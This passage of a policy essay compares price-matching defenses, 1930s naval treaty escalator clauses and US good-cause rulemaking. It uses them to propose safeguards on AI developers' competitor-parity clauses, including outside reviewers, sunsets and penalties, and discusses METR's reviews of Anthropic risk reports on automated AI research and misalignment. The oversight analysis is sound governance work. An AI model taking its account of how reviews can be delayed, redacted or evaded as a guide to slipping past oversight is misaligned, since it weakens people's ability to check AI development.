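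The U.S. Supreme Court added in *Standard Oil Co. v. FTC* (1951) that the competitor's price must be lawful. But if the seller meets the conditions, the defense succeeds even when the discount harms competition. Congress had therefore given matching a rival's price priority over the Act's purpose of preventing that harm.

The strict view created a problem, because the surest way to check a competitor's price is to ask the competitor. Gypsum board manufacturers telephoned each other to ask what they were charging particular customers. When the government prosecuted them for fixing prices, they replied that they were only making sure they could use the defense. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this excuse in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). A seller needs only a good-faith belief, not certainty, that it is matching a rival, and antitrust law still subjects exchanges of price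 information to close scrutiny.

The Court suggested other ways to support that belief. A seller can ask the buyer for documents, see whether other customers report similar discounts, and consider whether the supposed price fits what it knows about the market. A buyer's threat to take its business elsewhere also counts as evidence. The law review article *Sherman Act and Robinson-Patman Act* welcomed the decision because sellers could now show good faith and cut their prices without contacting competitors.

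Sellers may meet a rival's price but not knowingly beat it, which leaves room for good-faith mistakes. The year after *Gypsum*, the Court considered a milk deal between Borden and the grocery chain A&P. Borden offered to save A&P about $410,000 a year. A&P's buyer replied that the offer was "not even in the ballpark" but would not reveal the competing bid. Borden then doubled the savings it offered, and its price turned out to be well below the competitor's. The Court held that Borden had met the test because it had acted in good faith on what it knew.

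In *Falls City Industries v. Vanco Beverage* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court also loosened the link between the seller's response and the rival's offer. Falls City, a brewery in Louisville, charged wholesalers in Indiana more than those in Kentucky. The court of appeals had refused the defense because the brewery created the difference by raising prices rather than cutting them, and because it charged one price throughout each state instead of responding customer by customer. The Supreme Court held that section 2(b) was "not so inflexible" and that a seller may respond to competition across a whole area if that is a reasonable way to meet it.

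Steuer (2023) thinks that no other Supreme Court opinion on the Act has had as much everyday impact as *Falls City*, and that any assessment of the prospects for reviving the Act must consider the defense. Critics of the Act, who think it keeps prices high, may welcome the defense's influence. But it is a warning for a drafter who wants the underlying rule to keep working, because the defense began with a reasonable and prudent seller matching a particular lawful offer and now covers reasonable responses to conditions across a whole state.

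Sellers can do without inspecting their rivals mostly because customers tell them about rivals' prices. In a case about outboard motors, the Fifth Circuit described how Mercury tried several times to sign up a chain of boat dealers and learned from the refusals that its prices weren't competitive with the existing supplier's. Buyers sometimes bluff, as A&P's did, but this usually does limited harm because a seller who believes the bluff offers a lower price on the motors or milk.

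### The naval escalator clauses

Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of those limits. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) recounts that the three therefore added a safeguard, later called the escalator clause. A party could exceed its limits if it judged that new naval construction by a country outside them materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

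In July 1936 Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. It cited an emergency in the Mediterranean and the more than 70 submarines that European countries outside the agreement had started or planned. The United States announced "very reluctantly" that it would keep the same amount. Japan then kept surplus destroyers and submarines to match the British excess. A rivalry in the Mediterranean had led to larger fleets in the Pacific, although Italian submarines posed little threat to the United States or Japan there.

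*Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records an American statement to the Japanese embassy accepting Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required more submarines, so Japan did not have to prove its need. The Americans had suggested that Japan invoke the treaty's exception clause, because it was the only way the treaty allowed anyone to exceed the limits. They preferred an openly claimed exception to a breach, even if they couldn't question Japan's reasons.

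The second London treaty, which the United States, France and Britain signed in March 1936, has a stricter version. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Under its Article 25, a party could exceed that limit by going through four steps:

1. A country outside the treaty authorizes, builds or acquires a ship that breaks the limits.
2. A party notifies the others, stating precisely how far it wants to depart from the limits and why.
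3. The parties consult, to keep the departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party may depart from the limits, subject to anything they have agreed.

The treaty used an even simpler trigger for guns. It set a maximum caliber of 14 inches, which would rise to 16 if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1, 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. Everyone could see whether Japan had agreed, so no government had to find out what it was building.

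Japan had refused to sign the treaty and kept its plans for battleship tonnage secret. On February 5, 1938, Britain, the United States and France asked Japan about those plans. Britain wanted an answer by February 20 and warned that without satisfactory assurances it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938).

Japan refused to disclose its shipbuilding plans. In its reply, summarized in the Press Association's *Details Refused*, Japan saw no logic in assuming that a country that kept its plans secret must be building oversized ships. It said that it had a smaller navy than Britain or the United States and could not safely disclose what it was doing. This was a respectable argument, since a weaker power has more to lose from revealing its plans.

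The Americans knew that their evidence was thin. Moffat's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs* records a disagreement between the US Navy, which wanted to use Article 25, and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London. Davis did not think the government could certify that Japan had authorized or built oversized ships. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances and needed no such proof. In effect, the drafters had offered a smaller exception to a government with weaker evidence, because Article 26 only let a party change its building program for the current year, whereas Article 25 lifted the limits for the rest of the treaty.

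In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) agreed on March 8 that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation, but the United States still went along with invoking Article 25. Hull then proposed wording for the formal note in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, saying that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received. The clause required an actual ship, but the governments invoked it on the basis of rumors and Japan's silence.

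As rumored, Japan had begun building the Yamato, the largest battleship in history, in November 1937. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, traces what American intelligence knew about it. In January 1938 the US naval attaché in Tokyo reported two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage" than 35,000. British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons. Yet in October 1942 American naval intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. A message intercepted a year later reinforced the mistake about the guns, because Japan had given its 18.1-inch guns a misleading name. Analysts raised their estimate to at least 60,000 tons only after an aerial photograph was taken in February 1944, and some still considered a ship that size impractical.

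The parties were right that Japan had exceeded the limits but badly wrong about by how much. Japan was no more candid in public. After the Americans invoked the clause, *Japan Going Ahead* reported the view of Japanese naval circles that larger foreign ships would compel Japan to build larger ones too. Japan had started building the Yamato months earlier.

Consultation had more effect than the trigger. In March Hull had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting a new upper limit. Kennedy's *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting in April at which the French feared that building without a limit would spread to smaller ships, and the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. In May Hull agreed to 45,000 tons, and a few days later he explained that the British arguments were largely why the United States had accepted any limit.

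The three governments signed the new limit on June 30, three months after the notices. According to Hansard (1938), the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest they could agree on, and that Britain did not intend for now to go above 40,000 tons. The most ambitious party had set the ceiling for everyone, but the others could still stay below it, and having a ceiling helped them plan more than a treaty without one would have. War in Europe began 14 months later, so nobody can know how long the new limit would have held.

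### Writing an AI clause when rivals keep secrets

A notice period is the easiest of these devices to borrow because it requires no knowledge of the rival. OpenAI's clause requires an acknowledgement but no set wait. It could require, say, 30 days' notice before any reduction takes effect, or a shorter period if the developer can justify it. In the notice, the developer would name the rival, list the safeguards it plans to lower, and state their new level, as Article 25 required for ships. A wrongly accused rival could then respond before the safeguards are lowered.

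The developer would lose a month of competition. That might be serious if the rival is about to take most of the market, but OpenAI paused for two weeks in 2026 and remained a leading developer. Attackers might also learn from a public notice which model is badly guarded. The developer could send such details to a government or an outside evaluator and publish the rest. Similarly, parties to the naval treaty kept each other's building plans confidential until the country that supplied them chose to publish.

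A strict trigger works only for facts that outsiders can establish. Testers can find out whether a released model helps with a dangerous task. They learn less about a model that runs on the rival's own servers, where the rival may monitor users, close suspicious accounts or limit access to customers it has vetted. Even if a tester gets a dangerous answer, the rival may have noticed and been about to ban the tester.

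Models with downloadable weights are easier to judge. The original developer can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers, and anyone can test whatever protections remain in the weights. If the exception covered only these releases, which a rival cannot reverse, outsiders could check whether it had been triggered. It would not cover a reckless rival that keeps its model on its own servers, but a developer can seldom prove that such a rival is reckless.

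The good-faith standard from *Gypsum* is a poor fit. The Supreme Court could tolerate mistakes about prices because they mostly led to lower ones, whereas a developer that acts on a mistaken belief that its rival is careless increases the danger. The A&P case shows how easily an honest competitor can go further than its rival when it can't see the offer it is matching. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct is rightly stricter, although it would be a stronger safeguard if the company had to convince someone outside it.

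*Gypsum*'s methods of corroboration are more useful than its standard. To check its claim about a rival, a developer could ask customers of both companies what protections they have encountered, look for independent test results, compare the claim with the rival's published reports, and ask the rival directly. Comparing safety measures raises much less antitrust concern than comparing prices, but companies that would rather not exchange details could have a third party test both models and report only which is better protected.

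Another limit in price law would change AI clauses more. Under *Staley* and *Standard Oil*, a seller can't defend price discrimination by showing that it matched an unlawful price. An equivalent AI clause would not let a developer copy a rival that was breaking safety laws, and regulators would deal with the rival instead. As more governments regulate frontier AI, competitor-parity clauses with this limit would apply in fewer cases, because the worst behavior is the most likely to be illegal. The limit would help little when the rival is in a country without such laws.

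Secrecy is not proof of weak safeguards, though Britain treated it as proof in 1938. It is good evidence only where openness is normal, which is not yet the case among AI developers. Suppose that 30 percent of rivals have weak safeguards, that 95 percent of those refuse to describe them, and that 70 percent of well-protected rivals also refuse, because they want to keep trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. A refusal then raises the chance that a rival is weak only from 30 to about 37 percent. If only 10 percent of well-protected rivals refused, it would raise the chance to about 80 percent.

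Even 80 percent may not be enough when wrongly skipping a wait could do far more harm than waiting unnecessarily. A sensible clause would therefore treat a rival's silence as a failure to confirm. It could still require the developer to ask, because publishing the question puts some pressure on the rival to reply and leaves a record others can check.

A supermajority requirement would only partly work for AI companies. Finland's five-sixths rule works because members of Parliament belong to parties that want different things. An AI company's directors mostly answer to the same owners, so a five-sixths vote among them might be no harder to get than a simple majority. A veto for people with a separate duty, such as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, would be closer to the Finnish arrangement. They could question the company's account of its own model, but they would know no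 more than its executives about what a rival was hiding.

The burden of proof is even harder to transfer. A laid-off worker who thinks an employer's excuse is false can challenge it in court and stands to gain weeks of pay. A member of the public who doubts a developer's claim about its rival usually has no court to go to and no personal loss to claim. Unless someone else can reject the claim, the developer is the sole judge of its own case, as Japan was in 1936.

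Developers that had agreed on common limits could borrow more from the naval treaties. They could make any departure conditional on notice and consultation, and agree in advance to negotiate a new limit rather than abandon limits. They could also offer a smaller and shorter exception to a company with weaker evidence, as Article 26 did. The companies would have to decide beforehand who could refuse a claim, because in 1938 the Americans chose the larger exception despite doubting the evidence, and no other party stopped them.

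A developer can escape any of these limits by amending its own framework. The clause should therefore apply the same notice period and duty to give reasons to any amendment that lowers safeguards, including an amendment to the clause itself.

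## Reviewing an exception after it has been used

People will sometimes claim an exception they don't qualify for, however carefully it is drafted. A real emergency leaves no time to check the claim first, so somebody has to check it later. For that check to work, the claimant must write down its reason when it acts, because a reason written afterwards can be made to fit whatever happened. Somebody other than the claimant must judge the reason and see the evidence, including what the claimant would rather withhold. Bad claims must also have consequences, or they will still be worth making. US rulemaking formally includes all of these requirements, but the consequences are often weak.

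### The finding and the court

Courts judge an agency on the reasons it published with its finding of good cause, and its lawyers can't substitute better ones during the lawsuit. Those reasons are harder to review when the agency has skipped the comment period, because the record contains little beyond what the agency chose to put there, and the judge has no evidence from opponents to compare with it. Courts partly make up for this by demanding specific facts, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Sorenson*.

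Judges have disagreed about how much to trust the agency's finding. Some courts decide for themselves whether good cause existed and give the agency's view no weight, which lawyers call de novo review. Others apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, under which the finding stands if it was reasonable and the agency reasonably explained it. Still others decide the legal questions themselves but defer to the agency on the facts. (These categories are blurry. The Congressional Research Service reads *Sorenson* as an example of the mixed approach, while Seidenfeld (2023), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, reads it as de novo.)

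The choice of standard may matter less than it seems. In February 2007 the Attorney General issued an interim rule that applied a new federal registration law to sex offenders convicted before Congress passed it. People prosecuted for failing to register challenged the rule in several appeals courts. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits both used the deferential standard, but the Eleventh accepted the Attorney General's reasons for skipping public comment and the Fifth rejected them. The Sixth Circuit reviewed the reasons de novo and rejected them, and the Third rejected them without choosing a standard.

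The Congressional Research Service thinks *Loper Bright* has probably settled the dispute in favor of the mixed approach. Agencies still have a good deal of leeway, because arguments about emergencies are usually about facts, such as how large the threat is and how soon it will arrive.

### What happens when the agency loses

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" a rule that an agency issued without the required procedure, but also to consider whether the error did any harm. Agencies that took no comments at all rarely convince a court that the error was harmless. Nobody can know what the missing comments would have contained, so courts have held that a complete failure to ask for them is harmful if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. An agency might still win if its rule was the only reasonable one.

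The usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. Some scholars and judges doubt that the Act allows a remedy this broad, but courts still use it often. A court can also send the rule back to the agency to fix and leave it in force meanwhile, after weighing the seriousness of the defect against the disruption vacatur would cause. Courts seldom do this when the agency skipped comment entirely. If the agency violated only the 30-day delay, the remedy is much smaller. Two appeals courts have treated the rule as ineffective for just those 30 days.

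Vacatur may not deter an agency from making a weak claim to an exception. Suppose that notice and comment takes 14 months. An agency that follows the procedure has its rule in force for 22 of the first 36 months. Another agency skips the procedure, loses in court after 10 months and then starts notice and comment. Its rule is in force for the first 10 months and the last 12, which is also 22 months. The date of the ruling makes no difference, as long as the agency has time to finish the procedure within the 36 months. If nobody sues, or the agency wins, the agency that skipped the procedure has its rule in force for all 36 months.

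On these assumptions, the worst result of skipping the procedure is as good for the agency as following it. A lawsuit brings legal fees and embarrassment, and businesses dislike a rule that is withdrawn and later reinstated. But an administration that expects to lose the next election may value the early months most. If the court leaves the rule in force while the agency corrects the procedure, the agency gets its 36 months even though it lost the case.

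### Later comment as a cure

Courts long disagreed about whether an agency that wrongly skipped public comment can fix the mistake by taking comments on its interim rule and then issuing a final one. Some did not count these later comments, because commenters have less influence over a finished decision than over a proposal. Others asked whether the agency had shown "real open-mindedness" towards the comments.

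Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, describe the resulting case law as a mess. They argue that giving agencies no credit for late comment periods would discourage them from taking comments after wrongly skipping prior comment, while giving full credit would make prior comment nearly optional. They propose that courts presume a rule issued this way invalid and let the agency rebut the presumption. The agency could point to how it responded to the comments, and the court would also consider its motives for skipping the procedure and whether the public had a fair say.

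The Supreme Court took a much more lenient view in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter & Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In October 2017, three departments issued interim rules that let more employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans. After taking comments, the departments issued nearly identical final rules in November 2018. An appeals court held that they had not kept an open mind, but the Supreme Court held that the Act contains no open-mindedness test. It treated the request for comments on the interim rules as equivalent to one on a proposal, and found any technical violation harmless. It did not decide whether the departments had good cause in 2017.

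One advantage of the decision is that it gives an agency facing a lawsuit a strong reason to read its comments and issue a final rule, which agencies often fail to do. Judges are also poorly placed to tell whether officials have open minds, since an agency that changes nothing may have considered every comment and found none of them persuasive. But the decision leaves courts with little reason to ask whether there was ever an emergency, and an agency that nobody sues has no extra reason to finish its rule. Hickman and Thomson later criticized the Court's reasoning.

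Seidenfeld, a law professor, would go further and have courts accept good cause more readily when an agency issues an interim rule. Notice and comment has become much slower since 1946, and people go without the benefits of a good rule while they wait. An interim rule delivers those benefits early and still lets the public improve the final version. But the agency would need evidence that the interim rule was objectively better than leaving things alone, and a difference in values would not be enough. Courts would also have to guard against interim rules becoming permanent and agencies growing attached to their first version.

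That attachment is the hardest problem for later comment, because a comment that would have changed a draft may now look like a demand to disrupt everybody who has already complied. Hickman and Thomson's presumption handles this better than Seidenfeld's proposal because it makes the agency show that the comments had a real chance of changing the rule. Seidenfeld's proposal is better where the facts are clear and delay does serious damage.

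The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, has tried to let agencies act quickly while still taking public comment afterward. In 1983 it advised against making the good cause standard stricter. In 1995 it urged agencies to invite comments on rules they had issued in a hurry and to answer the significant objections. If an agency did so, the Conference encouraged courts not to overturn the final rule solely because the agency had lacked good cause at the start. In a 2024 recommendation on public engagement under the exception, it again supported interim final rules, along with direct final rules for uncontroversial matters.

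*Little Sisters* gave agencies most of the leniency that the Conference had asked courts to show. But agencies don't have to follow the Conference's advice, so doing what it asked of them in return is still largely voluntary.

### When the rule is gone before the ruling

Courts generally won't decide a moot dispute, one in which a ruling would no longer make any practical difference. Once an agency replaces an interim rule with a final one, courts may dismiss a challenge to the way it issued the interim rule. The challenger can attack the final rule instead, but *Little Sisters* protects that rule if the agency took comments. Together, these doctrines can let an agency claim an emergency and enforce its rule for a year or more without a judge ever deciding whether the emergency was real.

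Some rules take full effect before a court can act. In 2001 the Agriculture Department offered sugar farmers surplus sugar from government stocks if they destroyed part of their crop. It did not take comments first. In *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002), the D.C. Circuit found that it should have, but farmers had already plowed the crops under. The court wrote that "the egg has been scrambled" and left the program in place.

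Judges make an exception to mootness for short-lived actions that are likely to affect the same party again. A case also stays live if somebody is still suffering the consequences. People prosecuted under the 2007 sex offender rule could keep challenging it after the Attorney General issued a permanent version, because they still had convictions to overturn. A right to compensation also keeps a civil case live, which is one advantage of the back pay that laid-off workers can claim.

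A ruling on an expired rule can be useful even if it helps nobody directly, because opponents can cite it against the next weak claim for an exception. An outside reviewer free to judge expired claims could issue such rulings.

### Sunsets

With a sunset, a measure lapses on a set date unless somebody acts, so nobody has to sue to end it. An agency that wants to keep its rule has to finish the ordinary procedure. Three existing sunsets differ mainly in how easily the agency can postpone them.

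| Measure | Lapses after | How it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary federal tax regulations | 3 years | The Treasury issues a final regulation |
| Medicare interim final rules | The agency's deadline for a final rule, normally no more than 3 years | The department publishes a notice explaining the delay, and another each year |
| California emergency regulations | 180 days | A separate office approves up to two extensions of 90 days each |

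Congress imposed the tax limit in 1988. The Treasury must also publish each temporary regulation as a proposal, so the comment process starts at the same time. The law did not cover older regulations, and some stayed in force for decades, including 1988 rules on how much work makes somebody an active participant in a business. A sunset for new measures therefore does not limit existing ones.

The government argued that Congress had excused temporary tax regulations from prior comment by setting conditions for them, including a sunset, so the Treasury didn't need good cause. A federal court in Texas rejected the argument in 2017. A drafter can prevent it by writing that the sunset applies in addition to the other conditions.

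Medicare's version, from 2003, is less strict. If the department misses its deadline for the final rule, it can keep the interim rule in effect by publishing an explanation, and it can do this again every year. Requiring a public explanation is better than requiring nothing, but the department can still postpone the final rule indefinitely.

California has the strictest process of the three because it adds an outside check at the beginning. An agency must ordinarily tell interested people at least five working days before it files an emergency regulation. The Office of Administrative Law, which is separate from the agency, then has ten days to decide whether the facts show an emergency, and convenience or speculation is not enough. If the agency knew about the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must explain why it didn't. This requirement addresses urgency that an agency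 creates by waiting. An emergency regulation can normally last at most 360 days, including extensions, which the office may approve only if the agency has made substantial progress on a permanent regulation.

California exceeded even this limit during the pandemic. Its workplace safety board adopted emergency COVID-19 rules in November 2020 and used both of its extensions. The governor then allowed a third by executive order, and permanent rules did not replace the emergency ones until February 2023. The office could enforce the board's deadlines but had no power over the governor. The legislature can also declare by statute that a regulation counts as an emergency, so the office does not have to decide its main question, whether an emergency exists.

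Under the Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, interim final rules in general would lapse within 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure for a permanent rule. As the Congressional Research Service describes the bill, the agency would only have to start that procedure. Agencies leave so many interim rules unfinished that a deadline for finishing would be more useful.

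### Who reviews AI developers

The only checks on a developer's claim that a rival has triggered a competitor-parity clause are company boards, outside evaluators and one California statute. No court or state office reviews these claims.

Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements. It requires board approval for policy changes and commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a risk report without assessing whether the risk was acceptable.

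Anthropic must also document when competitors affect its decisions. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own systems add little to it, its next risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public may learn the reasoning well after the decision.

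Anthropic describes external review of the reports themselves as an experiment. It has committed to a full review only when a report covers models that the company has concluded can automate AI research and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so by August 2026.

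The rules for a full review are good. The reviewing organization can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and they judge its redactions as well as its reasoning. They have 30 days to publish their comments and can write what they like as long as they protect confidential information. But the review may finish after the board has seen the report, and Anthropic isn't required to change a decision if the reviewer disagrees.

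Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Voluntary policies lack a recorded reason, an outside enforcer and a penalty.

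The duty has two gaps for competitor-parity clauses. It applies when a developer changes its framework, so invoking a clause already in the text doesn't trigger it. A developer could also argue that the law doesn't cover a clause in its voluntary policy if it addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document. Anthropic says it does this in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI does it in its Frontier Governance Framework. The law also doesn't require the justification to be a good one, although a developer that lied about its risks could be penalized.

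### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 give some idea of how well outside review works. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and that it contained a miscounted survey response. METR published its original review along with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

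According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic's report also relied on evidence that it did not include, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company that has to justify its redactions can avoid having to do so by never putting sensitive material in the document.

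The terms were weaker for a review of the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto makes favorable reviews less convincing, because readers never learn of the reviews a company blocks. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

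In November METR published two reviews based on much wider access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR used this access to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. The public August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

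The difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the rate of AI progress as part of its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is useful evidence about self-assessment because Anthropic's public wording still favored the company, even though it had written down the uncertainty and shown it to an outsider.

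More broadly, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with that figure, but METR was much less certain of it. Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and that the team was not unanimous.

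Readers can't narrow that range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because publishing faster training methods could worsen the race that safety frameworks are meant to restrain. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

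METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles this about as well as a reviewer can. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers must therefore trust METR about the evidence it couldn't discuss, but they can see how much of it there is. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May and November, which is a good reason to believe it when it agrees.

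Timing is a bigger weakness. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 113 days after that date. This is fast for a careful study, but a developer that used a competitor-parity clause to release a model early could have gained most of the benefit by then. METR's findings also didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

Reviewing a parity claim would be harder still, because the rival holds half of the evidence. An evaluator that works with several developers might have seen both companies' evidence, but its promises of confidentiality might prevent it from using one company's evidence to judge another's claim. Developers would need to agree in advance that a reviewer may use their evidence for this purpose and publish only the conclusion.

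### A clause with review built in

The example clause below combines a record, a reviewer, a sunset and a consequence. Its time limits are illustrative, and it would add to any rules limiting when the exception can be invoked.

1. **Record.** By the day it lowers a safeguard, the developer publishes which safeguard it is lowering, what the rival did, and how much risk the change adds. It gives the full evidence to the reviewer on the same day.
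2. **Reviewer.** An outside organization, chosen before any claim arises, reports publicly within 30 days on whether the evidence supports the claim. The developer may redact technical details but not the conclusion.
3. **Sunset.** The lower safeguard lapses after 90 days. The developer may renew it once, for another 90 days, if the reviewer agrees. After that it must restore the safeguard or amend its framework by the ordinary procedure.
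4. **Consequence.** If the reviewer rejects the claim, the developer restores the safeguard within 7 days and delays its next major release by twice the time it had used the exception.
5. **Limit.** The developer may not use the exception to publish model weights, because nobody could reverse that after a bad claim.

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that gives detailed help with making toxins. A second developer has a filter that blocks the same help but also blocks many honest chemists. The developer invokes the competitor-parity exception, loosens the filter for questions that the rival's model already answers, and keeps monitoring accounts. The reviewer puts 200 dangerous questions to both models. The rival's model answers 160. The second developer's answers 120, including 9 that the rival's can't. The reviewer supports the claim of parity except for those 9, and the developer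 blocks them again.

After 90 days the rival's weights are still in circulation, so the reviewer agrees to renew the exception. By day 180 the developer has to propose a permanent change and defend it. The honest developer has spent some staff time and accepted some unwelcome publicity, but it hasn't had to keep a useless safeguard while waiting for permission.

Suppose a developer has a model ready to launch but needs four more months to finish its monitoring system. A rival has released a similar model on its own servers and won't describe how it monitors users. The developer claims the rival has no adequate monitoring and launches at once. The reviewer sends the rival's model a series of suspicious requests from test accounts, and the rival suspends most of them within hours. On day 30 the reviewer rejects the claim, and by day 37 the developer has withdrawn the model until its monitoring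 is ready.

If the developer only had to restore the safeguard, it would still have gained 37 days of sales. Under the clause it must also delay its next release by 74 days, for a net loss of 37. If the reviewer had missed the false claim, the developer would have gained the full 90 days. Assuming a day of delay hurts the developer as much as a day's head start helps it, a developer can expect to gain from a false claim unless the reviewer has at least a 71 percent chance of catching it. If the delay were four times the 37 days instead of twice, a 45 percent chance would be enough. A reviewer who often lacks the rival's evidence might not catch 71 percent of false claims, so a clause with a weak reviewer needs a heavier penalty. No penalty can undo harm that users did with the model during those 37 days.

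The developer might also refuse to delay its next release. If the clause were part of the framework it publishes under SB 53, refusing would break the law as well as a promise. But the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 million a day, so a single maximum penalty of $1 million would be less than a day's revenue.
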